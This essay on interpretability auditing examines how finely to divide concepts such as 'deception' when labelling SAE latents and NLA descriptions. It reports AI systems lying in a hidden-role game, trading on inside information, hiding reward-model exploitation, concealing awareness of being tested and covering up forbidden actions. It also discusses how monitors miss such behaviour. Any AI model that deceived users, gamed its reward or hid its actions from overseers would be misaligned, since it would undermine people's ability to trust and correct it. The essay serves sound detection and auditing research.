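*The Secret Agenda*, the study by DeLeeuw and colleagues mentioned in the first section, gave language models the transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler, a board game in which players have hidden loyalties. The model plays the secret leader of one side and wins if the others elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon liars. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

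All 38 models lied at least once, but that measure is coarse because it doesn't distinguish a model that always lies from one that lies occasionally. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 games, while the study reports a rate of 100% for what it calls frontier models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lied in both of its two games could still have a true rate as low as about 16%.

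DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined latents in Gemma 2, using automated labels. Besides the two deception latents described in the first section, latents labelled "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most examples of lying. Only one of the expected latents, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

The conclusion depends on whether secrecy counts as a kind of deception. An auditor who treats all five latents as one "deception" group, and raises an alarm when any of them fires, would conclude that the group detected the lies, even though four of the five failed when tested separately. The grouped result may overstate how well the latents detect lies, because every player in the game has a secret role and the secrecy latent might fire just as much when the model tells the truth. A fair test would compare lies with honest answers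 in the same game.

The researchers also tried to stop the lying by adjusting latents in Llama 3.3 70B. In this version of the game, about snails and slugs, the model kept saying "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the slugs. They adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, and none made it tell the truth. Turning down a latent for bananas, by contrast, did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Changing latents related to the model's identity often produced repetitive, incoherent text.

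These steering results are weaker than they look. Only the attempts to turn deception latents down are informative, because turning one up should not make a model more honest. If the latents were already inactive, as most were in Gemma 2, setting them to zero would change nothing. And if the SAE had split deception into many latents, turning down one at a time would leave the others in place. Steering a model away from a word is also easier than steering it toward the truth, because it can avoid mentioning bananas in many ways but has only one honest answer about its role.

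### Sorting replies without labels

In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that offered an opportunity for insider trading. They sorted the replies into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and all others, which they called refusals. Without using these labels, they then mapped the cases by the activations of about 65,000 latents, so that similar cases were close together. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

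This comparison groups replies by whether the model traded, not whether it lied, though DeLeeuw and colleagues describe it as separating deceptive replies from compliant ones. A model that made the trade and openly admitted using inside information would be in the deceptive group. In the smaller model, the latents that differed most between the groups had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These differences could arise because some replies contain a trade and others explain why the model won't make one.

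The researchers also chose those latents because their averages differed most. The largest differences among 65,000 latents will include some impressive ones even in random data, and testing every latent at the 5% level would produce about 3,300 false positives. The clusters don't depend on that selection, so they are better evidence that the activations contain information about the replies, but they don't show that the information is about honesty.

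The two tasks involved different behaviour, and only the first checked the latents against clear lies, so they don't show that unlabelled activations succeed where labelled latents fail. Running the unlabelled method on lies and honest answers from the game would be a much better comparison.

### Why were the deception latents silent?

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that no single latent captures strategic deception. There are at least four more specific explanations, and each predicts something different.

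The labels may be too broad. A latent called "deception and betrayal" might fire only on stories about traitors. "Betrayal in fiction" would then be a better label, and researchers would not expect the latent to fire during the game. They could test this by comparing how often it fires on stories, news reports and first-person lies.

The researchers may also have looked at the wrong latents. They searched for labels about deception, but the relevant latent could have a label such as "claims about one's own identity". In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe an approach that starts with activations instead of labels. Their team had compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and first selected the latents whose activations differed most. For the game, researchers could compare lies with honest answers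 to see whether any latent consistently separates them. They would have to check any such latent on new games, for the reason given above.

Absorption is a third possibility. A narrower latent, perhaps for false claims in games, might have fired on these cases in place of a general deception latent. Researchers could test for this as Chanin and colleagues did with the word "short", but they would first need agreed examples of deception to train a probe.

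Finally, the model may not represent the lie as deception. It was told to win a game in which players are expected to bluff, so it might represent "I am a Snail" as a good move or as a line spoken by a character. A probe that reliably detects lies to users would then fail on the game, even with access to all the activations. If so, the latents correctly separated bluffing from deception, and the auditors were wrong to expect them to fire.

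I expect the first and last explanations to matter most, because automated labels usually come from general text and lying in the game is very different from an ordinary lie to a user. But the published results don't distinguish between the four explanations, and more than one could be true.

The steering may also have failed because SAEs are a weak steering method. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple methods steer language models better than SAEs do, so a latent might represent deception correctly and still be a poor tool for preventing it. The banana result shows that steering with SAE latents could work on some topics, but not that it was strong enough to change a strategy.

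### Safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to risks including security flaws and backdoors in code, open and subtle bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), lying, power-seeking, and dangerous content such as instructions for making biological weapons. Some latents concern "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to misbehave. Manipulating these kinds of latents changed what the model wrote.

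Many of the latents cover both examples of something and discussion of it. One fires on code with security flaws and on abstract discussion of such flaws. This breadth is evidence that the model connects the two, and it helps an auditor search for anything related to security. But an auditor who used this latent to measure how often the model writes insecure code would also count explanations of how to avoid it.

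Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such latents and called the research very preliminary. They also said their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it faithfully captured the model's computations.

They also found that rarer concepts generally needed a wider SAE before they had a latent of their own. Stories and articles about lying are common, while cases of a model strategically lying to its user may be very rare in the training text. An SAE could therefore have several latents that respond to text about lying but none specific to the model's own lying. The lack of such a latent would then reflect the SAE's width and training text more than the model's honesty.

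### Searching for a hidden objective

Coarse latents cause less trouble when auditors use them only to decide what to investigate. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and used it to test auditing methods. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Teams that didn't know the objective tried to discover it, and SAE latents helped some of them.

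In a search like this, a latent only has to point towards useful evidence, which the team can then check in other ways. The broad "deception" latent from the worked example would do this moderately well despite its 10% precision. Someone reading transcripts at random would find a false statement in one of every 25, compared with one in every 10 if they read only those the latent flags. Using both latents would improve this to about one in every 3.6.

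A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. With 25% recall, the broad latent would miss every one of three unrelated lies about 42% of the time. Unlike in most audits, the experiment's designers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a team had found it.

Auditors can also look for changes inside a model instead of searching for labels. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models faults, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The comparison helped an auditor find these faults. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had. The neurons responsible for a new fault may therefore have ordinary labels, and an auditor who looked only for alarming ones could miss them.

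This approach needs a copy of the model from before the change. Even with a list of changed neurons, auditors still have to decide whether the changes amount to one new behaviour or several.

### Detecting harmful text

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons can detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and the words their outputs promote. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

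Some of the classifiers' advantage may come from learning the test's definition of harm. Suppose a test counts instructions for making a bomb as harmful and a news report about a bombing as harmless. A neuron for explosives will fire on both. A classifier that has seen labelled examples of each can learn the distinction, even if it is no better at recognising explosives. If the test counted any mention of explosives as harmful, the neuron might do just as well. Researchers could measure this effect by scoring the same detectors against both a broad and a narrow definition of harm.

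Accuracy is too coarse a measure to show whether a model has forgotten something. "Unlearning" methods try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and researchers usually check them by testing whether the model's accuracy on relevant questions has fallen. Accuracy could fall because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer uses it. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity questions appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who counted every wrong answer as successful forgetting would overestimate the model's safety.

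SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for activation patterns for narrow elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", instead of broad categories such as "cybercrime". It then combines these elements with logical rules. A particular combination might indicate a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up private details. The researchers hope that people will share and improve the rules, as they already do with rules for detecting malicious software.

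A rule can greatly improve precision. In the worked example, an auditor with perfect detectors for fiction and scam warnings could flag only "deception, but not fiction or a scam warning". This would reduce the flagged transcripts from 100 to 10, all of them real cases. Recall would stay at 25%, because excluding transcripts can't add any that the deception latent missed.

Real detectors also make mistakes, and those accumulate. If a rule requires three elements and each detector independently recognises its element 90% of the time, the rule will catch only 73% of the cases. Whoever writes the rule still has to decide which elements to use and how broad each should be, so the problem of how finely to divide "cybercrime" becomes one of how finely to divide elements such as "personal information".

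An auditor can train a classifier on many latents at once without naming what each one represents. In 2024 Bricken, Marcus and colleagues explored using such classifiers to detect whether a model was representing biological hazards in response to a prompt. They presented the work as preliminary, and classifiers trained directly on the raw activations were highly competitive. With either kind of classifier, the labelled examples determine what counts as a hazard, so the people who label them have to choose the level of detail.

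### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish findings about a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. How researchers obtained a finding determines whether it would change if they divided the model's features differently. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This finding is based on the model's performance, so relabelling its features would not change it.

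Findings about what a model privately believes are more sensitive to the level of detail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that a tool for translating activations into sentences helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed these findings with independent methods.

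"Evaluation awareness" could mean that a model concludes a conversation is a test, notices that some details look artificial, or thinks about tests because the user is writing one for a piece of software. Counting all three would raise the reported frequency, but one clear case of a model concluding that it is being tested is enough to show that unspoken evaluation awareness occurs. How finely auditors divide the category therefore affects estimates of how often it occurs much more than the finding that it occurs at all.

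How finely features are divided can greatly change what an investigation of a single incident concludes. Lindsey writes that AI systems, including Claude, have sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Suppose a model deletes a log file after doing something forbidden, and a latent labelled "concealment" fires. If that latent fires in 80% of cover-ups and 40% of routine deletions, its firing only doubles the odds of a cover-up. A narrower latent that fires in 60% of cover-ups but 2% of routine deletions would multiply the odds by 30. An investigator who initially thought there was a 20% chance of a cover-up would raise that to 33% if the broad latent fired, or to 88% if the narrow one did.

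## How can an auditor choose the level of detail?

An auditor can start with the question the audit has to answer and separate two meanings only if the difference between them would change the answer. The auditor then has to check which of those distinctions people can apply reliably. Builders of text tagged with word senses have published two rules that help, one based on the purpose of the tags and the other on how well annotators agree.

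### Three nested levels of sense

Palmer, Babko-Malaya and Dang (2004), in *Different Sense Granularities for Different Applications*, arranged verb senses in three levels of detail and left the choice of level to the user. The broadest level comes from PropBank, which marked who did what to whom in newspaper text. It divides senses mainly by grammar. For example, "left" has different senses in "John left the room" and "Mary left her daughter-in-law her pearls" because the first involves someone leaving and a place, while the second involves a giver, a gift and a recipient.

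The middle level consists of groups of WordNet senses. PropBank's departure sense of "leave" contains one group for going away ("the ship leaves at midnight") and another for leaving something behind ("she left a mess"). The finest level consists of individual WordNet senses, which separate leaving a mess from forgetting one's keys.

Annotators agreed on more than 90% of uses at the broadest level, 82% for the groups, and 71% for individual WordNet senses. For 95% of uses, the group belonged to a single PropBank sense, so anyone who couldn't choose between two fine senses could usually fall back on a broader one.

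The right level of detail depends on the application. One search engine returned the same pages for a question about what people call a hit film and a question about whom to call for one. Broad senses of "call" would be enough to tell those questions apart. Translation between Chinese and English may need every distinction in WordNet and some finer ones.

Labels for features could be nested in the same way. "Deception" could contain "deception the model describes" and "deception the model commits", and the second could contain lies to users and false labels meant to mislead a monitor. Strict nesting causes problems when a meaning fits under two broader labels. If the model lies while playing a character in a game, it both describes and commits deception, so the auditor has to choose one label or count the case twice.

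### Reliable information gain

Cinková, Holub and Kríž (2012), in *Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging*, proposed a score that rises with finer senses only while annotators still agree on them. For a sense $t_j$, the reliable gain is

$$RG(t_j) = p(t_j \mid t_j)\log_2\frac{p(t_j \mid t_j)}{p(t_j)} \;-\; \sum_{k \neq j} p(t_k \mid t_j)\log_2\frac{p(t_k \mid t_j)}{p(t_k)}.$$

Here $p(t_k)$ is the share of all tags that are $t_k$. Among cases where at least one of two annotators chose $t_j$, $p(t_k \mid t_j)$ is the share in which the other chose $t_k$. The first term raises the score for agreement on $t_j$, and the sum lowers it for each sense that annotators confuse with $t_j$ more often than its frequency would suggest. The score for the whole list is the average over all senses, weighted by how often annotators use them.

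In an example from an earlier section, two annotators sorted 100 uses into two similar senses, A1 and A2, and a third sense, B. They disagreed on 20 uses, and each time one chose A1 and the other chose A2.

| Senses | Kappa | Average reliable gain |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and B | 0.70 | 0.67 bits |
| A1 merged with A2 | 1.00 | 0.88 bits |
| A2 merged with B | 0.56 | 0.37 bits |
| All merged | undefined | 0 bits |

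The last row shows the main advantage of using gain instead of a target for agreement. For half the words, Ng and colleagues' program could reach its agreement target only by merging all of the word's senses into one, whereas a single sense always has a gain of zero.

Cinková and colleagues tried the score on the verb "submit", with three annotators and 50 sentences. The annotators often confused submitting to a superior force with submitting to an unpleasant rule. Merging those two meanings, and adding a rare variant to the main pattern of presenting a document for approval, raised the average gain from 0.62 bits to 1.27. The original five tags would have given 1.61 bits with perfect agreement, so disagreement had lost well over half of the possible gain.

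The score penalizes confusion between senses, which is a design choice. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much can be learned about one annotator's tags from another's, never rises when senses are merged. Merging A1 and A2 in the example lowers it from 0.98 bits to 0.88, because the annotators could partly tell the two senses apart. An auditor who can tolerate noisy tags might therefore keep a distinction that reliable gain would remove.

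The score also depends on how often each meaning occurs, which matters more for audits than for dictionaries. Suppose 60% of a latent's firings are on fiction, 39% on scam warnings and 1% on the model's own lies, and labellers never disagree. Merging the lies with the scam warnings would reduce the gain only from 1.04 bits to 0.97, but it would remove the one distinction the auditor cares about. The description-length criterion from an earlier section also ignores how much a rare event matters.

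### Can a feature fail a test for ambiguity?

Some tests for word senses have possible counterparts for features. These are reasoning by analogy and not an established method.

By Quine's test, a word is ambiguous if it is both clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. An honest warning about a scam is about deception but deceives nobody, so the label "deception" is ambiguous. The latent may still have one meaning, if it fires on any mention of deceit regardless of who commits it.

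The "so did" test, which makes two uses share a single sense, can't be reproduced by copying one latent's firing between texts. If a researcher copied a firing from a scam warning into a story about a liar and checked whether the model continued normally, every latent would pass, because a latent always adds the same direction and a firing of strength 3 is identical wherever it comes from. Copying all the activations at that point could be informative, but it would no longer test a single latent.

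A better test is whether researchers can remove one trigger's effect while leaving the other's in place. They would trace which earlier units activate the latent on scam warnings, then silence those units. If the latent stopped firing on scam warnings but still fired on fictional liars, and the model still understood the stories, the two triggers would have separate routes into the latent. If every attempt weakened both responses, the triggers would probably share a route.

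A persistent researcher could cheat at this test without meaning to. Any two sets of texts activate somewhat different units, so the researcher could probably also separate stories about spies from stories about unfaithful husbands. Kilgarriff made the same complaint about ingenious contexts for the "so did" test. One control would be to divide the fiction at random and try equally hard to separate the halves. A division that works much better than the random one isn't arbitrary, but dividing spy stories from stories about unfaithful husbands might also pass, so the control doesn't settle how finely to divide.

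The comparison with words fails because features have no speakers. Nobody has intuitions about when a feature should fire, as listeners do when they find "John likes blondes and marshmallows" odd, and no community's understanding can establish what a feature means. Researchers can instead intervene on a feature, which they can't do with a word sense in somebody's head.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added sentence suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is good evidence of what the feature does in that task, but it doesn't show whether refusing a would-be poisoner and refusing a would-be hacker are one function or two. Reporting the recovery separately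 for each kind of harm would help answer that.

### A procedure for the "deception" latent

There seems to be no standard procedure for choosing the granularity of a feature's label. The rules above suggest one with six steps:

1. State the audit question.
2. List the candidate meanings.
3. Have two labellers independently sort held-out firings, meaning firings that nobody used to write the label.
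4. Merge two meanings only if the labellers confuse them and the question doesn't need them apart.
5. Change the latent's strength and compare the effects for each remaining meaning.
6. Report the finding at two levels of detail.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model lies to its users. The candidate meanings for a feature are liars in fiction, reports of real frauds, scam warnings, the model's lies and its honest mistakes. A random sample of the feature's firings would contain few false statements by the model, so the auditor adds more until they make up 40 of the sample's 100 firings.

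| What the latent fired on | Labellers agreed | Labellers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Liars in fiction | 30 | 0 |
| Fraud reports or scam warnings | 9 on reports, 9 on warnings | 12 |
| The model's lies or mistakes | 14 on lies, 14 on mistakes | 12 |

If the disagreements are equally common in both directions, the average reliable gain is 0.47 bits when the auditor keeps all five meanings. It rises to 1.13 bits if the auditor merges fraud reports with scam warnings, and to 1.57 bits if the auditor also merges lies with mistakes.

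The auditor should make only the first of those merges. Neither a fraud report nor a scam warning is a lie to a user, so separating them wouldn't change the answer. But the audit is about the difference between lies and mistakes, so if the labellers have trouble telling those apart, the auditor should give them better evidence. For instance, the auditor could show them whether the model answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to lie, then have them sort a fresh set of firings. If they still disagree as much, the auditor can report a range. The labellers agreed that 14 of the 40 false statements were lies, and at least one of them called 26 lies, so the range is 35% to 65%, and sampling error would widen it.

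For the intervention, the auditor lowers the latent's activation while the model is making a false statement and again while it is warning about a scam, then compares both effects with that of an equally large change in a random direction. If the warnings become vaguer and the lies stay the same, the latent may accompany lies without contributing to them. If lies and mistakes change in the same way, the latent probably doesn't distinguish them, and the auditor needs another signal even if the labellers can sort the transcripts well.

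In the previous section's audit, the auditor would report 100 transcripts for deception of any kind and 10 for the model's own false statements. The auditor should also publish the sorted firings where privacy allows, so that someone with a different question can regroup them.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A newer method has no fixed list of features to label. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, writes a new description for each activation vector. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives the vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The activation reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the average error

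$$\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original vector, $z$ is the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received such a vector as input in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five things a language model would be considering at the end of each. They trained both modules on these lists, after which the reconstructions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the vectors. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer to favor descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

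Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, the same kind of exercise as the 2025 experiment in the previous section. The model had learned dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, because it believed that the system scoring its answers favoured them. An AI agent had to discover this common cause. The paper reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

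SAEs did not reliably help because their latents picked out single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of exploiting a flawed scorer. NLAs helped agents connect a habit to that idea, but did not significantly increase the number of habits found. Descriptions from an NLA trained about two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never the general idea, which appeared only in descriptions from just before the midpoint. An auditor's choice of layer may therefore also be a choice of level of detail.

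### Does granularity become a matter of wording?

With an NLA, nobody has to decide in advance whether "deception" is one meaning or five, because the verbalizer can write "deception" at one token and "a con man's lie in a spy story" at the next. But the instructions for the warm-up texts, which asked for features of roughly 5 to 15 words each, still influence its level of detail, as does the length limit on the finished descriptions.

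Training does shape the content of the descriptions to some extent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences did much more damage. The reconstructor therefore uses the information in the details, however they are worded.

The detail can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in which the researchers deliberately filled the warm-up texts with false statements. After reinforcement learning, this NLA accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that had started from texts that had not been falsified. Yet only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the other. Training quickly removed padding, such as a sentence calling for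 the destruction of Carthage, but hardly corrected the false claims. One possible explanation is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word correctly, and that this accounted for most of the variation they captured.

The NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate, especially on broad claims. In the same test, its accuracy was 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about a named entity and 24% for claims about a detail. For a passage on Korean historical records, it could name the subject correctly and then cite a source the passage never mentioned. Like annotators labelling word senses, NLAs do better with broad categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

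An auditor who wants to count something also has to decide how finely to sort the descriptions. To measure unspoken evaluation awareness, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if a language-model grader found awareness in any of them. They found it hard to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that merely mention a format. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and matched the grader 97% of the time, so people can apply the distinction, but drawing it elsewhere would have changed the totals.

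Anthropic reports that, with the researchers' line, the rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude. In a separate set of 50 coding transcripts from inside the company, the grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers use these figures to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

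A case from the same audit shows how much can depend on interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, so a coarse count would include this transcript. But the references appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, and the researchers concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. Tracing the computation through SAE latents supported part of this account, namely that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

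An auditor can also use NLAs to intervene at a chosen level of detail. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Claude a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. An auditor could similarly replace "lying to the user" with "telling a story about a liar" and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Such edits don't always work. An attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded only about half the time.

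Compute limits how far NLAs can replace latents. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor could use a broad latent to select passages for an NLA to describe, which would take little compute for the selection, but the NLA would then not be run on the cases that the latent missed.

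### Choosing by purpose without choosing the answer

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable components. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

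The change makes finding one correct list of features less urgent. To monitor for cover-ups, an auditor only needs features that separate cover-ups from routine deletions. Those features don't have to be right in general, as they would for a full decomposition.

One objection is that auditors who choose categories to suit a purpose can get whatever result they want. A developer who wants a reassuring report could split deception into so many kinds that each one is rare, and a critic could group fiction with lies to get an alarming total. Both could claim that their categories suit the question.

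Auditors can guard against this by fixing the divisions before they see the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so when they judged whether agents had found the hidden objective. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the written criteria until an automated grader matched their judgments, then froze the criteria and applied them to every run. However, before freezing the criteria, they had added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, the kind an NLA supplies. The clause seems reasonable, since an earlier version had given such evidence too little credit, but freezing criteria can't remove a bias they already contain. It would be better for an outside group with no stake in the result to write the criteria.

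Fixed divisions can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to list. Auditors can include an "other" category, and if they add a division after seeing the data, they can report it as exploratory until they have tested it on new transcripts. Descriptions produced without a specific question can help auditors find unlisted behaviour. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data. If they had asked a question-answering tool whether the model thought the user was Russian, the tool could have answered "yes" based on the question alone.
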